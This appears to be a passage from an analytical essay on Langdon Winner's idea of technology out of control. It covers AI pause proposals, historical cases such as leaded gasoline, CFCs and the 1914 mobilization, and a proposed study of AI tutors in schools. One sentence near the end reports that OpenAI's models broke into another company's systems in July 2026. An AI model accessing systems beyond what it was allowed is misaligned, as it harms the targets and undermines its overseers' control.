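Winner's remedies and a pause target different systems because they have different purposes. Winner needs a system that people already use, because he wants to learn from their difficulties in doing without it. Pausing work on a model that nobody has built takes nothing away from users, so it would leave him nothing to study. And two weeks without ChatGPT would not show whether the next model could help someone make a biological weapon. The signers of the 2023 letter did want companies to learn something during the six-month pause, but experts would have studied the models, with little public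 involvement.

The two approaches also differ in the role of consent. In Winner's method, the people who agree to stop bear most of the inconvenience. A dangerous AI model could hurt people who never used it, and those people gain nothing if a group of volunteers gives it up. Preventing such harm requires someone with authority over the developer, but that authority may not be accountable to the public. VandeHei reports that the administration had already "rejected or pulled back several models" without saying so openly. Such a system might prevent harm, but citizens could not learn from its decisions or contest them.

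How a pause would end matters most to anyone who fears that a temporary measure will become permanent. Under the 2025 statement, the prohibition continues until its supporters' conditions are met, and some scientists might never agree. The halt sought in the lawsuit could also be hard to end. Slashdot's *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026) says that it would last until the companies can address the potentially catastrophic risks, so a judge would have to decide what counts as addressing them. The six-month pause in the 2023 letter had the opposite fault, because it could have ended with nothing learned. A regulator could avoid both problems by publishing the tests a model must pass and a date for reviewing them.

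### Harm, slow effects and rivals

The most obvious objection to Winner's method is that disconnecting a system hurts the people who depend on it. His rule against endangering anyone only partly answers this objection, because it excludes the systems people most need to learn about. Consent does not fully solve the problem either, since a hospital's staff might agree to a trial whose harms fell on patients.

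Since about 2010 Netflix has run a program called Chaos Monkey, which switches off some of the company's servers at random during working hours, when staff are there to deal with the consequences. A hospital could similarly disconnect one AI tool for an afternoon, with the old procedure ready and extra staff on duty. Netflix's aim is only to keep its service running. A drill of a few hours would show whether the hospital's staff can cope without the tool, but not whether the tool is worth having. Finding that out would take a longer disconnection, which would have to start with work that can safely wait.

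Pausing new models would harm people who would have benefited from a later one, such as patients waiting for a drug that the model might have helped discover. A government could easily give these people too little weight because they are hard to identify, but the possible victims of an unsafe model are just as hard to identify.

Short trials can also miss slow effects. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, the gap between the groups in time spent socializing widened over the two weeks, and a greater sense of competence and autonomy appeared only in a follow-up survey two weeks after the break ended. Effects on professional skill or on how a school teaches could take years to appear. But on Nordmann's reading, a small test need only raise a question that people had not thought to ask, and others can then investigate it for longer.

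Longer trials are also difficult because companies replace their models so quickly. Zhao and colleagues ran their experiment between May and July 2026, and OpenAI had released newer models by the time they published it in November. A pause would let researchers study one generation of models for a year before the next arrived. This is the best reason to combine the two approaches, although supporters of a pause seldom mention it.

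The last objection, that a pause moves work to rivals, applies mainly to the pause proposals. A newspaper that gives up AI for a month may lose a few readers to a competitor, but a company that stops training models for a year could lose its place in the market. In the earlier example of two developers, stopping made sense only if the rival was likely to stop as well. Neither a California court order against five companies nor an act of Congress would bind developers in China.

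The encryption case complicates this objection. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. If a rival can copy the results, continuing the research may help the rival more than stopping would. The access restrictions OpenAI and Anthropic announced target the same danger and let the research continue, but they protect the findings only as well as the companies protect their own computers.

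## Did these mechanisms cause catastrophes or costly mistakes?

Whether pausing a technology, or disconnecting it to study it, is worthwhile depends partly on how much harm drift, reverse adaptation and the technological imperative have done. A disaster involving a large technical system may have had other causes, since people also do harm with tools they fully control. A mechanism caused a catastrophe only if, without it, the harm would probably not have happened or would have been much smaller. A catastrophe here means mass death, or lasting societal damage that is very hard to reverse. Wasting money, however large the sum, counts as a costly mistake rather than a catastrophe.

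### The mobilization of August 1914

Winner's most dramatic case is the start of the First World War, which killed about 10 million soldiers and 7 million civilians. On August 1, 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm ordered Germany's army to mobilize under the Schlieffen Plan, which sent most of the army west to defeat France before turning on Russia. Each of the army's 40 corps needed 6,010 railway cars. Later that day the German ambassador in London reported that Britain might keep France neutral. The Kaiser told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the army east instead, but Moltke replied that it could not be done.

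Winner took the story from Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August* (1962), and he acknowledges her evidence that Moltke was wrong. According to the passage, reproduced on the history blog Weapons and Warfare, the general staff had kept a plan for running all the trains east and revised it every year until 1913. After the war Hermann von Staab, who had been in charge of the army's railways, wrote a book to prove that he could have moved four of the seven armies east by August 15. HistoryNet adds that the railway staff practiced rerouting trains every year, and that Moltke never asked Staab whether the change was possible.

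Staab's book is weaker evidence than it seems, because he was defending his division's reputation. A reader quoted on the blog also found that he argued in general terms without using the details of the eastern plan. Stein (2021) explains in *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* that Moltke had canceled that plan in 1913, so Germany could not fight Russia without attacking France first. Germany's political leaders had approved the army's planning. The Kaiser's difficulty therefore came at least partly from a choice his general had made the year before.

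Winner replies that Tuchman's evidence was no comfort to the Kaiser, who knew how to start the mobilization but not how to change it. This is a fair point about his ignorance, but the army could at least wait. According to Historydraft's *Wrong Information*, the Kaiser insisted that the army stay out of Luxembourg until he heard from King George V, whose telegram made clear that the ambassador had misunderstood. Britain had made no such offer, so even a perfectly flexible timetable would probably not have given the Kaiser the war against Russia alone that he wanted.

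The historian A. J. P. Taylor argued that no one could stop the mobilization plans once they had begun. The National Archives' *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914* suggests that the alliances between the powers may have mattered more, with the railways as a catalyst. Many historians now emphasize deliberate choice. Annika Mombauer writes in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-Online that the governments in Vienna and Berlin used the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand to start a war they had long wanted, though she adds that historians still disagree about the war's origins. Lieber (2007) argues in *The New History of World War I* that German leaders knew what they were doing and did not lose control of events.

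Russia is a better example of the technological imperative. The Tsar wanted to mobilize only against Austria-Hungary, but his army had no proper plan for that, and his advisers warned that a partial mobilization would get in the way of a general one. He ordered a general mobilization, canceled it after an appeal from the Kaiser, and restored it on July 30 under pressure from his ministers and generals. The army's organization narrowed his choices, but by then Austria-Hungary was already at war with Serbia. Rigid plans may have made the war larger, particularly by sending the German army through Belgium, which gave Britain a reason to join. But there is little evidence that better plans could have prevented the war.

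### Bombing North Vietnam

The bombing of North Vietnam comes closer to meeting the standard. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Bombing as a Policy Tool in Vietnam* (1972), a staff study of the Pentagon Papers, cites an estimate that American air strikes killed about 52,000 civilians there. Winner quotes an August 1966 evaluation that found the bombing ineffective. A second evaluation in December 1967 reached the same conclusion, but regular bombing continued until November 1968. If the deaths were spread evenly from March 1965, about 30,000 came after the first evaluation.

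The attacks on North Vietnam's oil supplies show how misleading the damage counts could be. In the summer of 1966, American planes reportedly destroyed 70% of the country's bulk oil storage in a month. But the North Vietnamese unloaded tankers onto barges and stored the oil in scattered drums, and the Pentagon's own historians found no evidence that the country ever ran short of oil.

Officials could also disagree about what a number meant even when they all accepted it. By 1969 the military and civilian agencies agreed that air strikes were destroying 20 to 35% of the supplies passing through Laos. The military commanders believed this left the enemy's troops in the South short of supplies. The CIA and the Defense Secretary's office pointed out that those troops needed only 10 to 15 truckloads a day. To deliver 15 truckloads while losing 35%, North Vietnam had to send about 23, which it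 could easily do.

The official reasons for the bombing changed while the bombing went on, as reverse adaptation would predict. Officials first hoped to break Hanoi's will. When that failed, they emphasized cutting off supplies, and when that failed too, they returned to breaking Hanoi's will. But they had several aims from the start, including raising morale in South Vietnam, so they may just have shifted their emphasis to whichever aim still looked achievable.

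The military had a different explanation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *An Evaluation of the Effects of the Air Campaign Against North Vietnam* argues that nobody could properly judge the bombing apart from the rest of the war. Supporters of the bombing also blamed limits on targets and slow escalation, which gave North Vietnam time to adapt. The foreword to Van Staaveren's *Gradual Failure* (2002), an official history, says the Air Force had never operated "with so many restraints and to so little effect".

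Winner thinks the military system could not perceive the results of its own actions. That may describe the bombing's early stages, but in January 1967, well before the bombing ended, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told senators that no bombing he could contemplate would significantly reduce the flow of men and supplies to the South. The government continued the bombing, partly because it hoped to use it as a bargaining chip. Reverse adaptation may have helped prolong the campaign, but much of the harm followed from decisions by people who had read the evidence.

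Winner describes a peace feeler that failed because everyone forgot to cancel an air strike scheduled weeks earlier, which is better evidence of inertia. According to the committee's study, the bombing may also have contributed to the failure of contacts through a Polish diplomat in 1966. Nobody knows whether those talks would have ended the war.

### Lead in gasoline

Leaded gasoline probably did more harm than the bombing, and the case against drift as the cause is stronger. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and companies began to sell it in gasoline in 1923. Five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died of lead poisoning in October 1924. At a conference called by the US surgeon general in May 1925, the physician Alice Hamilton and the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that exhaust could also endanger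 the public.

A committee appointed by the surgeon general had only months to investigate leaded gasoline. It reported in 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban, but warned that the danger might grow if the fuel came into wide use, and asked for further public research. The government did little to follow up. For about forty years, the companies that profited from the additive paid for most of the research on its safety.

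The UN Environment Programme says that ending leaded gasoline use prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. That figure is rough because it comes from a 2011 model by Peter Tsai and Thomas Hatfield, who had to extrapolate from limited data. Even if it were ten times too high, about 120,000 early deaths would be prevented each year. Michael McFarland and two colleagues estimated in 2022 that lead from gasoline had lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 points per person.

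This was foreseeable drift. Each car released a little lead, and no agency was responsible for tracking the cumulative effect of decades of driving. Refiners could have used alcohol to prevent knocking, though it cost more and required a much larger volume. If the government had done the studies the committee wanted, it would probably have found the danger sooner, and much of the harm would not have happened. But the companies also made a knowing commercial choice to keep defending the product as evidence against it accumulated.

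The requirements of catalytic converters helped end the use of leaded gasoline. Most new American cars had catalytic converters from 1975 to reduce smog, and because lead ruins converters, gas stations had to sell unleaded fuel. Health rules then reduced the lead in the remaining leaded gasoline. The United States banned leaded gasoline for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

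### Chemicals that thinned the ozone layer

Midgley also helped develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators from the 1930s and later in spray cans. CFCs replaced gases that were poisonous or flammable, and no one at the time had reason to suspect that they would harm the upper atmosphere. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that sunlight would break down CFCs there and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light.

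Governments acted much faster than they had on lead. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which led to a worldwide phase-out. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the treaty will prevent about 2.3 million deaths from skin cancer among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. Scientists who advise the treaty's members expect the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level around 2066. In a 2009 simulation by Paul Newman and colleagues, without controls on these chemicals, two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065.

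This was an almost pure case of drift, and people stopped it before it became a catastrophe. It helped that a few companies made most CFCs and could develop substitutes, and that instruments could measure the damage. They were also lucky. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his 1995 lecture that bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. If the industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs, he said, there would have been an ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, before anyone was prepared for it.

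### More warheads than targets

American planners finished their first unified plan for nuclear war in 1960. It assigned four weapons with a combined force of 7.8 megatons to a Soviet city comparable to Hiroshima, according to Fred Kaplan's *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983). Together, they were about 500 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Daniel Ellsberg, who advised the Pentagon at the time, later wrote that the Joint Chiefs expected the plan to kill about 275 million people in the Soviet Union and China almost at once.

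Critics called this overkill. The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, and the world total at about 70,000 in 1986. Planners had a reason for some of the excess, since bombers might crash, missiles might fail and a surprise attack might destroy weapons on the ground. But the number of weapons also influenced the choice of targets. According to Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013), General George Lee Butler had the targets reviewed one by one when he took over the Strategic Air Command in 1991, and removed about three-quarters of them. The end of the Cold War had made some of those targets obsolete, but others had evidently been on the list because there were warheads to aim at them.

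*Atomic Audit* (1998), a study led by Stephen Schwartz, put the cost of American nuclear weapons from 1940 to 1996 at about $5.5 trillion in 1996 dollars. That figure covers the whole program, and nobody can say exactly how much of it was excess. No nuclear war has followed, so the overkill has so far been a costly mistake rather than a catastrophe. Its effect on the risk of war is disputed. The weapons may have deterred both sides from fighting, but keeping thousands of them on alert created more opportunities for an accident.

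In 1977 Winner wrote that accidental nuclear war had been a very real danger "for a time", and mentioned steps governments had taken to reduce it. Two years later, data from a training exercise appeared on live American warning screens as a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked their radar and satellites and found no sign of an attack. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false.

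### An airliner canceled and a shuttle built

President Kennedy announced the American supersonic airliner in June 1963, a day after Pan American Airways took options on the Anglo-French Concorde. The government had spent about $1 billion by the time Congress ended the project in 1971. Britain and France continued with Concorde, which they had expected in 1962 to develop for £150 million to £170 million. They spent more than £1 billion, and only their national airlines put it into regular service. The American cancellation eliminated thousands of jobs but probably saved the government from a much larger loss.

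The dispute over the airliner also led to useful research on the upper atmosphere. In 1971 the chemist Harold Johnston warned that exhaust from a fleet of supersonic planes could damage the ozone layer. The government paid for several years of research, which helped scientists study CFCs soon afterward.

NASA proposed the space shuttle while it was looking for a mission to follow the Moon landings, and the project went ahead. In 1972 NASA predicted that a flight would cost about $10.5 million, or some $57 million in 2010 dollars. Roger Pielke Jr. and Radford Byerly calculated in 2011 that the program had cost $192 billion in 2010 dollars, or roughly $1.5 billion per flight, about 25 times the forecast.

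NASA's forecast depended on frequent flights, so the government changed its needs to suit the shuttle, moving most of its satellites to it and cutting back its other rockets. The commission that investigated the loss of *Challenger* in 1986 found that pressure to keep up the flight schedule had contributed to the accident. The losses of *Challenger* and, in 2003, *Columbia* killed 14 astronauts. The shuttle also launched and repaired the Hubble Space Telescope and carried up much of the International Space Station, so the money was not all wasted. Astronauts might also have died in another spacecraft.

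### The seven cases compared

| Case | Main mechanism | Harm | Could people have stopped it? | Did they? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1914 mobilization | Imperative, at most as a contributor | About 17 million deaths in the whole war | They could at least have delayed it | No |
| Bombing of North Vietnam | Reverse adaptation, with deliberate choice | About 52,000 civilian deaths | Yes | In 1968, two years after the first evaluation |
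| Leaded gasoline | Drift, then commercial choice | By one estimate, over a million deaths a year | Yes, from the 1920s | Only after 50 to 100 years |
| CFCs | Drift | Damage to the ozone layer | Yes, from 1974 | Yes, mostly after 1987 |
| Nuclear overkill | Reverse adaptation and rivalry | Part of $5.5 trillion | Partly, since each side feared the other | Partly, with over 80% fewer warheads than in 1986 |
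| Supersonic airliner | Reverse adaptation and rivalry | About $1 billion | Yes | In 1971 |
| Space shuttle | Reverse adaptation | Part of $192 billion, and 14 deaths | Yes | In 2011 |

Of the seven, only leaded gasoline comes close to meeting the standard for a catastrophe. The two wars killed huge numbers of people, but governments were already trying to win by force, and the mechanisms at most widened the fighting or made governments slower to stop it.

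### What the record implies for AI

The rate of one catastrophe in seven cases should not be applied to AI. Winner picked his war cases to illustrate a loss of control, and the others are famous because something went wrong, nearly went wrong or cost a fortune. Hardly anyone writes a history of a technology that spread without a plan and did no great harm. If there were 1,000 such episodes and only one ended in catastrophe, the rate would be 0.1%, not 14%. Nobody has counted them, and the count would depend on how technologies are divided, such as whether the refrigerator and the freezer are treated as one technology or two.

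Even a long and complete record without a catastrophe would be less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose historians found 100 comparable technologies, none of which had caused one. If the true risk were 3% for each, the chance of such a clean record would be

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

or about 5%. The record would therefore make a risk much above 3% unlikely, but it could not rule out 1% or 2%. Few people would board an airplane with a 1% chance of crashing. The calculation also assumes that AI resembles the other technologies, which is what people who worry about it deny.

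A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave no historians to record it. Winner says that lapses of control in military systems are fairly rare and usually solvable, but that a future one may be "the one that finishes the story." If the world has been through 20 dangerous episodes, each with a 1% chance of ending human life, people had an 82% chance of surviving them all. If the risk was 10% each time, they had a 12% chance. An observer on another planet who saw them survive would have good reason to favor the 1% figure. But whichever figure is right, people who look back will always find that they survived. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in 2010 that this effect, which they called an anthropic shadow, can lead people to underestimate such risks.

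Other philosophers, including Teruji Thomas, think that survival still counts as evidence. A man who has pulled the trigger of a revolver 20 times, spinning the cylinder each time, can reasonably conclude that it was probably not loaded, even though he could not have concluded anything if he had died. This reply seems right. Our survival makes it hard to believe that each past episode carried a 10% risk, but it doesn't show that the next episode will carry the same risk as the others. The problem also affects only disasters that leave few or no survivors. Many people survived leaded gasoline and the First World War and wrote about them, and near misses such as the false alarm of 1983 can reveal dangers that are missing from the list of actual disasters.

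More encouragingly, people did change course in most of the seven cases, often against powerful interests. Congress canceled the airliner despite the jobs at stake, and governments that were still fighting the Cold War agreed to give up CFCs. AI shares some features that made CFCs controllable, since only a few companies train the most capable models and even fewer make the chips. People can also correct some AI mistakes quickly. After its models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI stopped part of its training within weeks, whereas the surgeon general's conference on lead took place 71 years before the American ban.

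But the corrections often came late, and the delay was tolerable because the harm built up slowly. Thirteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's warning and the Montreal Protocol, which was soon enough for chlorine compounds but would have been too late for bromine compounds. Even slow harm can go unnoticed if nobody measures it, as nobody in authority did for much of the history of leaded gasoline. Some possible harms from AI, such as loneliness or the loss of professional skills, would also build up slowly, and researchers have begun to measure them. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, however, most of the damage could happen within months.

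## Can the claims be tested?

Famous disasters are a poor sample for estimating how often Winner's mechanisms occur. A better test would also count the times when people steered a technology well, and would start from a claim that could be false. Winner makes three kinds of claim: labels for single episodes, a general prediction, and advice on how to look at technology.

When Winner calls a particular change "drift", the label is correct if the facts meet the definition, but it does not show how common such changes are. He also predicts that reverse adaptation will determine what people do more often as large systems take over more areas of life. That prediction would be false if reverse adaptation stayed rare or declined as these systems spread.

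Winner says in the introduction that people are not short of well-verified facts: "What we lack is our bearings." He mocks studies that link a technology to various social changes and then leave it "up to mankind to decide" whether the result is good or evil. He has a point, since a school can't decide whether to ban chatbots from measurements of loneliness alone. But people also need facts to find out whether they are adrift.

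Advice of this kind cannot be false, though it can be unhelpful if it leads people to see a loss of control in every change. Winner says he deliberately went to some extremes to jolt habits of thought. He also grants that his theory is usually "little more than an elaborate description", and that aerial photographs of the spreading technological grid might do as well. This understates his theory, which, unlike photographs, makes predictions.

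### The test Winner proposed

Winner compares two accounts of modern society. In the traditional one, people choose their ends and large systems supply what they ask for. In his own, society has to provide what the systems need to keep running. He suggests testing the accounts by finding out how much of the federal budget, or of annual consumer spending, fits each one. He thinks it is important to know which is closer to reality, but says that doing such tests is not his present purpose.

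The test would be hard to run. Some spending is easy to classify. Social Security takes about a fifth of the federal budget, and most of that money goes to retired people, as voters wanted. But much spending serves more than one purpose. An electricity bill pays for the warmth a family wants, and also for a power station that the company may have created demand for. Suppose researchers classify 30% of spending as chosen for its purpose and 10% as serving a system's needs, and cannot agree about the other 60%. The share that fits Winner's account could be anything from 10% to 70%. Winner also expects the share to rise, so researchers would have to classify spending from at least two years, far apart, by the same rules.

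An easier test would be to ask what happens to an organization after its purpose has gone. Political scientists have at least counted how many government agencies survive. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman found that 148 of 175 American federal agencies that existed in 1923 were still there in 1973. That seems to support Winner, but David Lewis reported in 2002 that 62% of the federal agencies created since 1946 had closed. He also found that a change of political control was one of the main causes, which counts against Winner's view that it often makes little difference who is in charge. Neither count settles the matter, because an agency may survive because people still need what it does. A researcher would have to identify the agencies that had finished or failed at their original task, and count how many found a new one that suited their staff and equipment.

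### The charge that nothing could refute the theory

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must rule something out. Used loosely, Winner's terms rule out nothing. Drift covers bad effects that nobody planned, and also good ones, because Winner says people count on pleasant surprises. Any change in an organization's goal can be read as reverse adaptation, the fitting of goals to means, and if the goal stays the same, one can say the organization has not yet come under enough pressure. A society that builds what a technology requires counts as obeying the technological imperative, and if it refuses, one can say it was never really committed to the technology.

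Winner complained of much the same fault in Ellul, who protects himself by saying that his patterns are not universal. This makes the theory more believable but harder to refute, since a single counterexample no longer counts against it. The charge is fair when the terms are used loosely, but less fair to the terms themselves, because strict definitions can exclude cases. The conditions for recognizing reverse adaptation, for instance, excluded or cast doubt on all the AI examples.

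People can also protect a theory by discarding cases that don't fit it. *No True Scotland*, by the blogger criticalmaas, discusses the idea that all civilizations arrive at the same technologies. If only societies with those technologies count as civilizations, the idea is true by definition. Defenders of Winner's theory could make the same mistake. New York City shut down its chatbot for business owners without trouble, and a defender could reply that the chatbot was not part of a large system, because the city did not depend on it. That is probably correct, but if "large system" just means one that people cannot shut down, no shutdown could be a counterexample. Researchers have to define "large" before they know whether a system was shut down, perhaps by the number of organizations that must coordinate to keep the system running.

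Another objection is that the theory covers too much. *Technology Out of Control*, a review essay on Winner's books in the journal *Critical Review*, argues that his reasoning would apply to any product of human culture, such as language. Nobody planned English spelling, and no one person can reform it. The essay concludes that people inherently cannot control cultural change as much as Winner seems to want.

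That conclusion is too strong even for language. In 1928 Turkey's government replaced the Arabic script with a Latin alphabet and required the public to use it within months. But the objection does show that any test should compare organizations that depend on large technical systems with organizations that do not. Winner himself says that the logic of the imperative is not unique to technology. If reverse adaptation is as common among charities and choirs as among power companies, it is a feature of organizations in general, and large technical systems have little to do with it.

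### Determinism and distance

Some of the argument about Winner arises because people use "technological determinism" for several different ideas. In a 1990 article on Karl Marx, the political scientist Bruce Bimber distinguished three of them. In the normative sense, technology determines a society when its members judge everything by efficiency and productivity and stop arguing about other values. In the sense of unintended consequences, technology has effects that nobody planned or can control. In the nomological sense, existing technology and the laws of nature fix what society will become, whatever anyone wants.

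Bimber thought only the nomological sense of technological determinism, in which the future is fixed, deserved the name. In the normative sense, a society that puts efficiency above all else is still governed by its own values, and in the unintended-consequences sense, the future is uncertain. Winner's reverse adaptation resembles the normative sense, and his technological drift is a matter of unintended consequences. His technological imperative may look nomological, but it is conditional, because people can give up the technology. So historians who show that people had real choices have refuted nomological determinism, which Winner did not hold.

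Historians also complain that machines seem to drive history only in broad accounts. In a 1988 survey of ten years of writing on technology, the historian Thomas Misa found that scholars gave machines a causal role in broad studies but not in close ones. Business historians stressed how technology had shaped the modern company, while labor historians described workers who blunted, changed or rejected the technology that managers tried to introduce. If the scale of a study determines its conclusion, neither group has tested whether machines drive history.

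Close studies contain more detail, but they too can miss things. Suppose that 100 hospitals each hold a long debate about new software, and 90 buy it because insurers will pay bills only in its format. A historian of one hospital would find doctors arguing and a committee choosing. Only someone who compared all 100 would clearly see the common pressure, though that person might not be able to tell whether it came from the software or from the insurers. Each kind of study can be used to check the other. If the pressure was real, the historian should find it mentioned in the minutes of the meetings, and hospitals that did not need the insurers' money should have bought the software less often.

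### Comparisons in Winner's own book

Winner came closest to testing his claims when he discussed the Russian Revolution. If technical systems impose their own requirements, changing their owners should make little difference. Lenin expected the opposite. On the eve of the October Revolution, he wrote that armed workers could take control of production within a day, and that engineers who had obeyed the capitalists would work even better for the workers. In 1918 he urged Soviet Russia to study and adapt the system of Frederick Taylor, an American engineer who had broken factory work into timed motions. Lenin believed that advanced technology would eventually let people abolish the division of labor.

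Instead, Winner says, the Soviet Union became productive and powerful but failed to abolish class or to give workers control. He thinks the demands of its technical systems were one important reason, but says it would be absurd to treat them as the only one. He also mentions war, economic crisis, factional conflict and the leaders' personalities. With so many causes, the Soviet case is a weak test. Lenin also chose Taylor's methods, so the old factories did not simply force them on him.

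A fairer test would compare similar machines under different owners in peacetime. The Mondragon cooperatives in Spain have manufactured household appliances and machine tools since the 1950s. Their worker-members elect the board and limit top managers' pay to a small multiple of the lowest wage. The cooperatives still have managers and specialized jobs. This suggests that modern manufacturing needs some division of labor, as Winner thought, but not the large differences in pay and power that usually accompany it.

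Evidence could also settle a disagreement between Winner and Ellul. Ellul expected technical systems to merge until the state controlled them all, and used electricity networks as an example. Winner predicted that large systems would be strong enough to resist state control. France nationalized most of its electricity industry in 1946, as Ellul would have expected. Texas power companies, however, kept their grid largely separate from those of neighboring states, partly to avoid federal regulation. It would take a study of many industries to show who was right more often.

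### Predictions that could fail

The table gives one prediction for each mechanism. A complement is something that people build or supply alongside a technology, such as roads for cars.

| Mechanism | Prediction | Rival explanation | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Someone documented most major harms early, and nobody with authority acted | A company knew of the harm and put profit first | Well-supported warnings usually led to limits in time |
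| Reverse adaptation | The tool came before the new goal, and survived failure at the old one | Managers or suppliers gained money or power from keeping the tool | Organizations usually drop tools that fail, or adopt the new goal as often without the tool |
| Imperative | Places that adopt the same technology build the same complements | Companies lobbied for the complements, or governments copied one another | The technology works for years in places without the complement |

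Listing major harms and looking for earlier warnings is the obvious test of drift, but it is biased because warnings are so common that a diligent historian can find one before almost anything. Zachary, writing in Technology and Society, thinks people have heard so many since 1945 that they risk becoming numb to them. Suppose experts give 200 warnings, officials ignore them all, and 20 prove right. A historian who starts from the 20 harms will find a neglected warning before each one, but will miss the 180 warnings that officials were right to ignore.

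Researchers should therefore start with the warnings. People who do not know how each case turned out could grade the evidence available at the time, and the researchers could then check whether stronger warnings led to more action. Some evidence suggests that false alarms are rarer than critics of regulation believe. A review in the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013) found that only four of 88 supposed false alarms were clearly false. But most of the 88 were cases that critics had chosen to complain about, so the review does not measure how many warnings everyone forgot because nothing happened.

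To tell whether drift or profit caused a harm, researchers need records of who knew about it and whether one company could have prevented it alone. Often both will have played a part, as with leaded gasoline.

The most useful evidence on the technological imperative comes from places that use the same technology but don't share the arrangements that usually accompany it. The Dutch own many cars, yet they make more than a quarter of their trips by bicycle. Every country with cars has roads and fuel stations, so cars probably do require those, but they don't require suburbs where people have to drive to buy milk. Likewise, the same appliances work in France, which gets most of its electricity from nuclear reactors, and in Denmark, which gets more than half from wind.

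Differences like these support the constructivists, who hold that social groups shape technology by choosing among possible designs. *Critical Constructivism*, an essay on technology and democracy, says that scholars can no longer deduce social consequences from a technology that supposedly follows a single track. This is a good objection to inferring a requirement from one country. But constructivists can also go too far, since no choice of design has produced a car that needs neither fuel nor electricity. Each complement therefore needs its own test. If one place has managed without it for ten years, that is strong evidence that the technology does not require it. Finding it everywhere is only weak evidence of a requirement, because governments copy one another.

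### A study of AI tutors in 2027

Reverse adaptation is the most important of the three for Winner's theory, and American school districts are a good place to test it. Their boards vote on contracts in public and keep dated documents, so researchers can read what a district wanted before a purchase. The hypothesis would be that when a tutoring program fails to improve learning, a district is more likely to keep it, and to justify it by how much students use it, if the tutor is an AI rather than a person. Human tutoring is the comparison because it serves the same purpose without tying a school to a large technical system.

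**Sample.** The study would follow 480 school districts that signed a one-year contract for extra math help in the summer of 2026, half for an AI tutor and half for a human tutoring program. Researchers would match the two groups on enrollment, poverty, earlier test scores and contract cost. They would include only districts whose documents set a measurable learning goal. Many districts set none, but the United States has about 13,000 to choose from.

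From January to March 2027, researchers would copy the original goals into a public register, before anyone knew the year's results. In spring they would collect scores from the tests that districts already use to track progress. Between May and September they would record whether each board renewed its contract and the reasons given in its documents and recorded meetings.

**Measures.** A program fails if it misses the goal recorded in the register. A district has shifted its goal if it renews a failed program and gives as its main reason either how much the program was used or a new aim that arose from the tool itself. For an AI tutor, the reason might be the number of messages students sent or the value of getting them used to AI. For human tutoring, it might be attendance. A district that renews a program because it has found a specific fault and plans to fix it is still pursuing the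 original goal, so it does not count.

Two people would classify each district separately, after someone had replaced words such as "chatbot" and "tutor" with neutral ones. They will sometimes agree by luck, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the two agree on 90% of districts and would agree on 60% by chance, kappa is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75, which is usually good enough. A value below 0.6 would mean that people cannot reliably recognize reverse adaptation even with written rules, which would be a serious problem for the theory regardless of what the districts had done.

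Suppose that half the programs fail, 120 in each group. If 40% of the districts with a failed AI tutor shift their goal, compared with 20% of those with a failed human program, the difference is 20 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 9 to 31. That would support the hypothesis. The researchers would announce in advance that they will reject the hypothesis if the whole range lies below 15 points. With this sample, and about 20% of the human-program districts shifting their goal, an observed difference of 4 points or less would meet that condition. A difference of 10 points would be inconclusive, because the range would run from about −1 to 21.

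The 15-point threshold is a judgment, and someone else might choose 10, which would take a larger sample. The exact number matters less than whether the researchers publish it before they see the results. Otherwise a supporter of Winner could call any positive difference a success, and a critic could dismiss any difference as too small.

Even a large difference could have other explanations. AI companies might offer steeper discounts or send more salespeople, so the study would record renewal prices and contacts with suppliers. A state grant might pay only for AI, which would give the district a financial reason to keep it. Districts that buy AI may also have been keener on technology from the start. Researchers could check this by looking at how the same boards treated ordinary educational software that failed in earlier years. If the boards kept that software just as readily, and for similar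 reasons, then AI has not made them more likely to keep products that fail.

Researchers could use the same documents for a small test of the technological imperative. They could list what each district with an AI tutor bought or changed to make it work, such as laptops, staff training or a new timetable. If nearly all the districts hired someone to manage the tutor, but 20 got full use out of it without doing so, then the hire was optional.

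Even if the study found no reverse adaptation in schools, it could still occur in power companies or armies, because a school can cancel an AI tutor far more easily than a region can replace its grid. A positive result would not confirm Winner's whole prediction, which is about growth over decades, but researchers could test more of it by repeating the study every two years. If he is right, the difference between the groups should widen as schools build more of their teaching around AI. His prediction will have failed in schools if the difference stays the same or shrinks while AI use spreads.
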